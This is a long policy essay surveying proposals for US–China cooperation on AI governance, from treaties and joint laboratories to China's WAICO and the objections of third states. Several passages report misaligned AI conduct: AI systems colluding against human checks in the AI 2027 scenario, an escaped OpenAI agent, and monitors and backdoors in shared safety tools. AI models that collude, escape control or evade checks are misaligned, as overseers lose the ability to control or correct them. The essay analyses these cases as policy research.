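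Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but think leaders would find it if they believed that superintelligence could kill everyone. This is plausible, but it means the treaty depends on that belief. A leader who thinks the danger is small and the military advantage large has strong reasons to stay out, or to sign and cheat. Better cameras would make such a leader more likely to get caught, but would not make compliance attractive.

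### When enforcement makes a directorate

If the United States and China formed a concert on AI and agreed on a limit for training, both would soon worry about a company in France or the Gulf exceeding it. To stop that company, they would need some power over other governments, which a concert alone does not give them.

A regime that restricts trade with outsiders is not necessarily a directorate. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-members in the chemicals it covers, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules. Both regimes are open, because an outsider can end the restriction by joining on the same terms as everyone else.

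A two-power concert gives other states no way to join. Whether it becomes a directorate depends on what a state such as France would have to do to get chips. Washington could sell them on condition that nobody used them for very large training runs, which would be setting terms for its own exports, as sellers of nuclear technology do. But if Washington and Beijing withheld chips until France banned all such runs, including those on chips from other suppliers, they would be dictating French law, and the concert would become a directorate even if they never threatened force.

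The MIRI draft makes the second kind of demand. Only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, and members must not obstruct reasonable measures against anyone else who tries. Scher and colleagues hope most states will join willingly in return for security and continued access to AI. Consent would make the directorate more legitimate, as it did for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but ordinary members would still have no vote in the Council.

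To enforce such a ban, the two powers would also need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply chips and chipmaking machines. They could press these suppliers to comply or give them a share in decisions, which would add members to the directorate.

Taiwan is an especially awkward case because Beijing would not let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan's chip factories, the most important in the world, would then follow rules that Taiwan had no formal part in making.

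Enforcement would be much weaker against the founders. The MIRI draft would let the Council switch off chips remotely when inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, but the Council acts by consensus. If inspectors suspected an American data centre, Washington could block the shutdown. Beijing could then protest, leave the treaty or sabotage the site, as in the mutual deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for atomic control in 1946, insisted that no great power should be able to veto its own punishment, but the Soviet Union would not accept that.

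The same treaty could therefore cut off Brazil's chips but leave no agreed way to punish the United States. Letting every member vote on penalties would reduce this imbalance, but the founders could then be outvoted, and decisions would take longer. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could respond quickly.

Narrower rules need less of this machinery. Nearly every state has already renounced biological weapons, so Washington and Beijing could agree on how their companies should test models for biological-weapons risks without imposing a new aim on anyone. They would still have to deal with open-weight models, but they could ask other governments to enforce their existing commitment, and the arrangement could remain a concert.

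## Joint laboratories, shared research and jointly built systems

Arms-control treaties limit what each country does on its own, while other proposals would have Americans and Chinese do some of their AI work together. These range from joint research on safety methods to a single shared laboratory, or even a jointly built AI system that both governments would have to obey. Pooling more of the work gives the two countries more reason to stop anyone else from doing the same.

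### Shared safety research

Joint research requires the least from the two governments, and scientists already do a good deal of it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers, although most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

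Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had such locks, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This Joint Verification Experiment helped their governments agree on how to verify compliance with their 1974 treaty limiting underground tests.

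Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research for four dangers. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Difficulty for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much compute a training run used | A partner builds in a hidden way to cheat | Lower |
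| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government pushes standards that favour its own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner tampers with the machines or misuses them | Higher |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | Testing techniques also improve the rival's models | Higher |

Verification is easier mainly because it confirms something a developer has already claimed. A method for proving how many operations a training run used doesn't make the next model better. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden ways to cheat by developing the verification software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

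Evaluations are riskier because a good test is meant to draw out everything a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers then added the phrase to their models' standing instructions. An American who shared a similar trick to test Chinese models for hacking ability would also make them better at hacking.

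The ranking covers the dangers of cooperation but not its benefits, so it isn't enough to decide what the governments should discuss. The subjects that MacCarthy and Schonander chose for the official talks a year later, such as attacks on computer systems and help with biological weapons, are among the most sensitive by these criteria. The comparison of testing methods that Bessent hoped for in November 2026 is too. Both may still be worth the risk. But agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident is one of the easier tasks, would carry little risk, and would fill the largest gap in the incident channel.

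When scientists exchange findings, they are engaged in consultation, because each institution keeps its own work, anyone can leave without penalty, and other states can do as they like. A shared computing cluster goes further. If neither country could use it without the other's consent, it would be a small condominium, though it would give neither government any say over the other's AI companies.

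### Versions of a "CERN for AI"

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes a joint project for safety research from a collaborative that gives its members access to the most advanced AI. People often call either one a "CERN for AI". According to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first suggested the idea publicly at a 2017 summit in the city.

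European governments founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory, in 1954 and still fund it, as Chatham House recounts. Each member state has one vote in its council. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. A frontier AI laboratory could copy the voting rule, but the publication rule, which made CERN easy to accept, would also give criminals access to any powerful model the laboratory built.

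*A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI" in quite different ways. Several have nothing to do with US–China cooperation. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, for example, would start with European states and trusted partners such as Canada.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, envisions a worldwide effort. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would favour a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered, "I think so", and said he had long hoped that developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence (AGI) approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). AGI is, roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can.

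In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes a more detailed plan for a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and grow. Its members would first design chips and data centres that even a hostile state could not break into. They would then pool safety research, and only after that combine their computing power to build AI far beyond human ability. Other countries would get remote access to it, or weaker versions to run themselves. The order matters because pooling the coalition's best methods before securing them would make them easier to steal.

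Brundage wants to centralise the technology while spreading control over it, but he doesn't specify which decisions would need consensus and which a majority. His coalition would be an open regime if latecomers got the same votes as founders. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes that one shared facility train all frontier models and that an agency carry out inspections. It adds a penalty, barring countries from accumulating large amounts of compute unless they make verifiable commitments to safe practices. This regime would also be open if every state could join on equal terms.

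A laboratory for the two powers alone would come much closer to a condominium. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if both powers always had the best model, neither could use AI to dominate the other. Because a model is software, the leader could give its rival a copy at almost no cost, but a promise to share isn't credible because the leader could hand over an inferior version and keep a better one secret. They therefore propose merging a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one, for instance OpenAI with DeepSeek, to form "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it. Each would receive its own version of every model, adjusted to its politics and values, and they would divide the computing power for running the models about equally.

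Washington would find that last condition very hard to accept. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States now has 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, so an even split of their combined share would leave each with about 41%. China's share would roughly quadruple, while the United States would give up more than two-fifths of its own.

The joint laboratory also has a credibility problem, because a government could send OpenSeek its second-best researchers and keep the best for a secret project. Goldstein and Salib answer that the joint laboratory would have so much talent and money that no rival could keep up. Their answer works only if both governments put in most of what they have, and if companies left out of the merger, such as Google and Anthropic, fall behind or stop.

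### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse any training run outside the laboratory above a suggested limit of 10^24 operations. Narrow systems, such as programs that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue. The MIRI draft treaty later adopted the 10^24 limit.

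Researchers would begin with models about as capable as those of 2023 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in separate groups on machines cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The paper suggests Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

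The member states would jointly support MAGIC and share its benefits, such as new medicines, but access to the research itself would be much narrower. Hausenloy and colleagues want staff to vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries, and favour "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". Many members would therefore accept the moratorium without seeing what the laboratory was doing. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members in a similar way.

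A member that broke the rules, or a state that never joined, would lose access to AI chips, their designs and the machines that make them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that powerful states like the United States and China could champion the project while committing early and credibly to let every other nation take part. They give no voting rule, though *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the proposal, promises "democratic oversight". With equal votes for all members, MAGIC would be an open regime with a very heavy penalty. If Washington and Beijing each kept a veto, it would be a condominium over the laboratory and a directorate over everyone else, since a council seat without a veto carries little power.

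### A common checking system in every product

Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, propose letting companies keep building their own AI while the US and China build a common safety mechanism into all of it. Friedman argued in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025) that without one, trade would collapse once AI was in every car, appliance and medical implant. He wrote that he would not accept a Chinese artificial hip that ran on Chinese AI unless the two countries had agreed on such a mechanism.

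In *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, Mundie describes a "trust adjudicator", software wrapped around an existing AI. It receives all of the AI's inputs and intended actions, and either blocks each action or approves it with a digital signature. Each country would supply its own rules in something like a huge edited wiki. The software would first check actions against existing laws, such as those against theft, fraud and murder. Where no law applied, it would apply widely shared moral ideas such as honesty and respect for life. In what he called a small but promising experiment, Mundie and some colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it rudimentary moral reasoning.

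The signature is the most practical part of the idea. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the wrapper, but the model's actions would then be unsigned, and a bank or power grid could refuse them. The signature would not help against a person who only wants instructions for making a pathogen, because people can read unsigned text.

National rules would also conflict. Suppose Chinese law required the maker of the artificial hip to send patients' data to China and American law forbade it. Friedman wants AI to follow the law of the country where people use it, so data from an American patient's hip would stay in the United States. But an AI trader in Shanghai that buys shares in New York operates in both countries, and someone would have to decide which country's rules took priority.

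Three working groups would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy, much as in nuclear arms talks. Friedman does not say who would own the software or how the two governments would vote on changes. If changes needed both signatures, the mechanism would be a condominium. Other countries could join and supply their own rules, but Washington and Beijing would tell them, "We have created a zone of trusted AI". Any country that wanted to trade with the two or connect to their systems would have to comply. For Brazil, this would be a directorate unless Brazil got an equal vote on the mechanism. Brazil could still write its own content rules, so the directorate would be milder than the one in the MIRI draft.

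Losing access would hurt the founders' companies as well. MacCarthy, who also thinks trade in AI can't survive without security guarantees, cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. By May 2026, in The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, Friedman had turned to the narrower and more urgent task of getting the two powers to work with leading AI companies against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

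### A laboratory with two keys

None of these plans quite describes a pure condominium. In a hypothetical one, a joint laboratory encrypts its model so that neither government can unlock it alone.

The secret key is a number k between 0 and N − 1. The laboratory picks a random number r from the same range, gives r to Washington, and gives Beijing the remainder after dividing k − r by N. If N is 100, k is 37 and r is 81, then Beijing gets 56, because 81 + 56 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 100. Either share alone is a random number and reveals nothing about the key, and a much larger N makes guessing the key impractical.

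Britain and the United States once had a physical version of shared control. From 1959 to 1963, Thor nuclear missiles stood at British air bases. A British officer had the key that launched the missile and an American officer had the key that armed the warhead, so neither government could use the weapon without the other. The two countries were close allies, and there was no danger of Britain becoming an enemy of the United States.

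A computer in an AI laboratory has to hold the model unlocked while running it. If the machines were in Nevada, American soldiers could enter the building and copy the model, and the Chinese key would no longer protect it. Some chips can keep data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it, but Brundage notes that their protected areas are too small for a full-sized frontier model. Using a neutral site or dividing the machines between the two countries would reduce the danger.

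The two governments would also have to decide how often the model needed both keys. If it needed them only at startup, each government would give up its veto once the model was running. If it needed them every morning, either government could stop the model within a day. This would make the condominium much stronger, but a dispute over tariffs could then shut down a hospital system that relied on the model.

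Equal keys would not give the two governments equal bargaining power either. If the laboratory stopped, the United States could fall back on its own companies, which have far more chips than China's. Beijing would lose more from a long shutdown, so it would probably concede more to avoid one. A ban on other laboratories would remove this American advantage but would also bring back the problem of third states.

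### An AI that enforces the treaty

A more extreme idea is to build an AI system that carries out the agreement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a fictional forecast. By 2029 in the story, both countries have AI far beyond human ability and advanced new weapons. They agree to replace their rival systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose purpose is to make both countries and everyone else flourish.

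The swap would happen gradually under international monitoring. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that neither side would need to trust the other, because once the swap is 30% complete, a government that broke the deal would have to fight the 30% of its own machines that already obeyed the treaty, as well as all of its rival's machines.

This reasoning is sound when the two start out equal, but less so when they do not. Suppose that strength depends only on compute, that the stronger side has A and the weaker side B, and that both have replaced a fraction f of their machines. A stronger side that cheats has (1 − f)A left, and faces fA + B. It is outmatched only when

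f > (A − B) / (2A).

With 72 for the United States and 10 for China, f must exceed 0.43. If f were 0.30, the United States would have about 50 units against 32 and could still win. China would be at risk for the first two-fifths of the process, unless the United States replaced that much of its own system before China began.

The bigger question is who commands the system when the two governments disagree. Suppose the treaty bans cyberattacks, and American officials break into a Chinese network to look for a hidden data centre. Washington calls this an inspection and Beijing an attack. If the AI acts only on instructions that both governments have approved, it does nothing, and the arrangement is a condominium with the usual paralysis. If it enforces its own reading of the treaty, neither government is in command. The Joint Court of the New Hebrides had a neutral president for such disputes,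 but he did not also control the police and the army.

An AI that enforced its own reading of the treaty would fit none of the seven arrangements, because the authority would no longer belong to states. A condominium would survive only if the two governments could still act together to amend the treaty or switch the system off. In either case, other countries would have no vote, and even if the AI treated them well, they would live under an agreement written by two governments.

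All this assumes that engineers can make such a system do what the treaty requires, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say is impossible today. In their scenario, the two AIs that design Consensus-1 have goals of their own, and the deal is a compromise between those AIs rather than between the countries. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. They offer this as a forecast of what might go wrong. It shows that checks on the common system are worthless if each government relies on its own AI to make them and the two AIs collude.

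### A project led by one power

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress from the research group Forethought, describes a shared project in which the United States leads and China is not a founder. Its model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. Washington wanted an American-led global system and a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

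The AGI project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would own shares, receive profits, and need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut them down. The project would also divide the encrypted models among the founders, so that unlocking a model would require the consent of six.

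Votes would follow ownership.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would hold 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds. If China bought the entire 23% for sale, and the countries in good standing voted their reserved 10% its way, China and those countries would have 33%, not quite enough to block a decision the founders agreed on.

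Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or about 68%, which is enough for a two-thirds majority. The separate requirement that six of the nine founders agree would still prevent the United States from deciding alone, but Forethought's draft treaty text omits it.

China could join as a minority owner. It could also stay outside and receive some profits and restricted access to the models, as long as it did not train above the limit without permission or attack members. If it refused these terms, members would cut it out of AI-related trade. Forethought left China out of the founding group because it assumed Washington would not accept China as a founder.

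This arrangement doesn't depend on China's consent. It is American hegemony for ordinary decisions and a directorate of nine for major ones, and China is among the states that must obey or face consequences. The table lists it alongside the two thought experiments and the proposals that include both powers.

| Project | Owners | Votes | Access to results | Penalty for leaving or breaking the rules | Other states | Arrangement |
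|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Each institution | None needed | Partners, often the public | None | As they like | Consultation |
| Growing "CERN for AI" | Unspecified coalition | Unspecified mix of consensus and majority | Members, then the world in stages | Unspecified | Join | Open regime, if votes are equal |
| OpenSeek | The US and China | Unspecified | Each gets its own version | Unspecified | As they like | Condominium, if each has a veto |
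| MAGIC | Member states | Unspecified | Benefits for members; research for a vetted few | Loss of chips | Join or lose chips | Open regime, or a directorate if the two powers keep control |
| Trust adjudicator | Unspecified | Unspecified | Everyone who installs it | Loss of trade | Comply or lose trade | Condominium over the mechanism; directorate over outsiders |
| Two-key laboratory | The US and China | Both must agree | As the two decide | The model stops | As they like | Condominium |
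| Treaty-enforcing AI | The US and China at first | Both must agree, or the AI decides | As the treaty says | The AI stops the violator | Obey | Condominium only while the two command it |
| Intelsat for AGI | Shareholders, 52% American | By share, with two-thirds for major decisions | Members; restricted access for others | Loss of AI trade | Buy in, comply or lose trade | Hegemony and directorate |

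### Leaks, deadlock and concentrated power

Critics worry most about knowledge leaking from a shared project, because researchers take home what they learn. For example, Hausenloy and colleagues write that the laboratory they propose might, in trying to make AI safer, find a way to get the same ability from a smaller and more controllable network. If the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest networks and get something much more powerful. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* says leaks from a multinational project would be hard or impossible to prevent, and suggests that this alone could make such a project undesirable.

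Goldstein and Salib reply that leaks between Americans and Chinese would be welcome, since the laboratory is meant to help both advance together. This addresses the fear of helping the rival but not the fear of helping terrorists. A paper on joint AI laboratories summarised by PYMNTS uses the facilities that handle the deadliest pathogens as a model for preventing that. The comparison is limited, because airlocks can contain a virus but not an idea that a researcher remembers. Brundage would give each group only part of the knowledge, but admits that too many internal secrets could make outsiders distrust the project. Leakage is a much weaker objection to joint work on verification, because both sides need to know the method anyway.

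Shared projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, a fusion reactor that the United States, China, Russia and others are building in France, is nine years behind schedule, and that private companies may overtake it. A nine-month dispute at a joint AI laboratory could erase the whole American lead over China, and companies outside would pass the laboratory. Brundage warns that a member country with a secret project could use its votes to delay the joint one while it caught up.

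The usual way to avoid deadlock is to stop requiring unanimity. *Lit review of some international organisations* traces a shift since the nineteenth century from unanimous decisions to majority and weighted voting. With two members, however, a majority is the same as unanimity, and unequal weights would put one of them in charge. Brundage suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no national project to protect. Washington and Beijing could also agree in advance on what happens in a deadlock. For example, the joint laboratory could keep existing models running but train no new ones. That would protect hospitals and businesses that use the models, though the laboratory could still fall behind unless other laboratories faced the same ban.

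A ban makes the remaining objection more serious, because whoever controlled the only advanced laboratory would have enormous power. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first project to develop AGI could become a world government. It therefore proposes a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares and an agreement that members must later replace. The critic of the CERN idea would avoid the problem by leaving development where it is and creating an inspection agency, which is also easier than merging companies run by rival chief executives.

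Supporters of a two-power laboratory can argue that American and Chinese officials would each watch closely for any attempt by the other side to take it over. But both sides would have much less reason to object to a use of AI that benefited them at the expense of a third country such as Brazil.

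## What other states lose, gain and answer

Most plans for joint American and Chinese control of AI would leave more than 190 other states without a vote. Almost nobody argues openly that those states should obey two governments they did not choose. But the reasons for letting Washington and Beijing decide are scattered through the proposals, and together they make an argument:

1. The United States and China have the decisive capability.
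2. Only they can enforce limits on it.
3. Two governments can agree faster than many.
4. Everyone else benefits from the safety that results.

The two should therefore set the rules for all.

### Testing the case for two-power rule

American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models, but they cannot take back the open-weight ones, some of which are only months behind the leading closed models. If Washington and Beijing agreed today to stop training larger models, they would control future development, but companies and criminals everywhere would still have the existing open-weight models. Beijing has also encouraged the spread of these models. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Slovak research institute, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China wants open-weight models to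 become the global default. Beijing would have to reverse that policy before it could help ration AI.

The chip supply chain is a problem for the claim about enforcement. After Washington restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it spent months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar controls, which they did in 2023. A joint US–China ban would need help from both countries again, as well as from Taiwan and South Korea. Japan's help would matter because it supplies chipmaking equipment and many of the chemicals used to make chips.

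Those suppliers could not easily refuse. Many of their machines contain American technology, which lets Washington legally restrict where they go, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. A Dutch company that defies Washington today can hope to sell to China, but it would lose that option if the two acted together. Still, each supplier could ask for a seat in return for its help.

Limits also depend on countries that chips only pass through. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) mentions growing tension over reports that Nvidia chips were reaching China through Southeast Asia despite American controls. Customs officers in the region could stop some of those shipments, but a government that had no say in the rules would have less reason to order inspections, and could promise to comply while inspecting very little.

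The arithmetic supports the argument about speed. If each government had an 80% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, two would both accept it 64% of the time and ten would all accept it only 11% of the time. But rivals may find it harder to agree than a larger group of friendly states. The United States and China took almost three years to get from a promised working group to an incident channel, whereas China found 28 partners for a new international organisation within a year of proposing it. Members of that organisation take on few duties, so the comparison overstates how easily large groups agree. Time saved in drafting can also be lost waiting for other states to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready to sign within a year of the superpowers' identical drafts, but France and China then stayed out for 24 years.

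The fourth premise is the strongest. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A state with no AI industry would gain from limits that prevented a catastrophe, and it might lose little. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, under the right conditions. If that gain built up evenly, a rule that delayed it by a year would keep the region's economy about 0.4% smaller than it would otherwise be.

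Most governments would probably accept that loss for the sake of safety. But they worry that the two powers would write rules that take far more from other states and present those rules as safety measures. Restrictions can also leave people less able to protect themselves. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend the company against OpenAI's escaped agent, but the models' safeguards blocked them. Roytburg reports that they used an open Chinese model instead.

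To distinguish a safety rule from a denial of technology, it helps to ask whether the rule binds the states that make it equally and whether an outsider can challenge it. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does well on the first question because its ceiling on training also applies to American and Chinese developers, but badly on the second because only the United States and China sit on the council that governs exceptions.

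Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that no limit can work without the United States and China. That gives the two countries a good claim to a veto. A claim to decide for Brazil needs the further premise that a state need not be consulted about a rule that benefits it, and few governments would accept that premise when applied to them.

### Ignored, consulted, invited or coerced

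Proposals treat third states in four ways. The differences lie in whether anyone asks for their view and in what happens if they refuse.

| Treatment | Example | What a third state may do | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | The US–China incident channel | As it likes | Some safety, if a warning helps to contain an accident | It gets no warning itself |
| Consulted | The 2025 proposal to "invite" countries such as Britain and Singapore to discuss extreme risks | Speak, if the two powers invite it | Information and a chance to persuade | The two control the guest list and the agenda |
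| Invited to join | Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Join on the same terms, or stay out | Protection and an equal part in the agreement | The freedom to do what the ban forbids |
| Coerced | The MIRI draft treaty | Obey, or lose access to chips | Protection, if the limits work | The final say over large training runs on its own territory |

Many small states would rather be ignored by the two powers than coerced, because a state that is ignored keeps its freedom. Consultation is worth more to states that have something the two powers need. The Dutch government could expect a careful hearing because Washington and Beijing would need its export licences, while a country with nothing to withhold would have to rely on persuasion.

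Besides the ban, Amodei wanted evaluation systems that governments could use to assess the abilities of frontier models, according to Xinhua. A country without a frontier laboratory could then check some of what American and Chinese companies claim.

The MIRI draft is coercive even though it also invites every state to join. A state would face severe consequences for staying out and would not get an equal vote if it joined.

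### China's organisation for everyone else

While talking to Washington, Beijing has also offered other states a forum of their own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Eight more signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The full list is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

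| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed on July 30 or 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Northern, western and central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| Eastern and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
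| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 states have nearly half the world's people. Current population figures put the share closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of the people in these states live in China.

The voting rules give China no special rights. Magliveras (2026) explains that the organisation's Council tries for consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 37 signatories joined and voted, a decision would need 25 votes. Any 13 states could block it, so China would need 12 others to do so. Each state would have 1/37 (2.7%) of the voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index.

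A minority could still carry a decision if many members stayed away, because the Council can meet with two-thirds of its members. With the original 29 members, a meeting needs 20, and a decision needs two-thirds of those, or 14 votes. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) With 37 members, a meeting needs 25 and a decision needs 17 votes.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras points out that with three members, two could hold a meeting and one vote could be enough for a decision, though on the usual reading of "present and voting" this would happen only if the other member present abstained. He fears that an organisation meant for the world could begin as a bilateral arrangement.

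China's influence will probably come from outside the voting rules. It hosts the headquarters, and Xi Jinping used the launch to promise developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. Even if every place went to the other 36 signatories, each would get only about 28 a year. The organisation may take money from companies, individuals and other outside sources if the Council approves, so a state with one Council vote could still pay for much of the organisation's work, partly through its companies.

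Experts in the CEIAS collection disagree about what the organisation is for. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 expects it to normalise Chinese ideas about state control of information through training, technical standards and contacts between officials. He thinks Serbia's membership should be "a wake-up call" for Europe. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks norms could spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Her account fits the organisation's known functions better, since the agreement concentrates on training, joint research and matching suppliers with buyers. Open-weight models would also give Beijing less leverage than chips give Washington, because Beijing could not withdraw a model that a foreign ministry had already downloaded,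 though it could withhold the next one.

Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications. A member can leave with a year's notice. The organisation is therefore an open regime, but so far it is for cooperation and has no limits on AI development to enforce. It also deals only with civilian AI, so Beijing can promise other countries a seat in Shanghai while discussing military AI with Washington alone.

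The states that matter most for enforcement have not joined WAICO. No G7 or EU country signed, and neither did South Korea, Taiwan or India. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines also stayed out, although most of their neighbours joined. An article on the Hungarian site Ludovika attributes the EU's absence to its AI Act, whose approach to regulation is unlikely to be compatible with WAICO's. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories aim to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* suggests WAICO was China's response.

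Few of the partners needed to restrict the world's supply of chips belong to the Shanghai-based WAICO. Its members could obstruct a rule by hosting data centres, letting chips through or voting against it at the United Nations, but they have less power to make one.

### What governments have asked for

Pakistan argued against rule by a few at the Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was replying in part to calls for developers to slow down, or "pace the frontier". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his warning that such pacing could become a new form of gatekeeping. He argued that if a few set the pace and restrictions held others back, existing inequalities would grow, and a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion". He accepted that uncontrolled AI would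 endanger everyone, but concluded that decisions about it "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

Dar thus accepted most of the fourth premise but rejected the conclusion. He wanted all states to participate in United Nations forums, and he wanted guardrails and confidence-building measures for military AI. According to Roytburg, Pakistan also said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

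Pakistan has experienced such denial. It never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the suppliers' rules have long kept it out of most nuclear trade. But it is not neutral. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Dar had signed the WAICO agreement in July, and his complaint matches Beijing's about American chip controls. "A handful of capitals" could include Beijing, but Dar did not apply it that way. He praised the Chinese initiative in the same speech.

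Other developing countries without such close ties to the organisation made similar demands. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is not among the 37 signatories, told the Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". She objected to their receiving standards they had not properly helped to write. According to Dunya News, Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI at the United Nations that year, up from five delegations four years earlier.

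UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that neither a few countries nor a few companies could govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him in support of the Chinese project, but his principle would also count against any deal between Washington and Beijing. The UN cannot yet give other states much say. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and Magliveras notes that neither this forum nor the UN's scientific panel can produce binding law.

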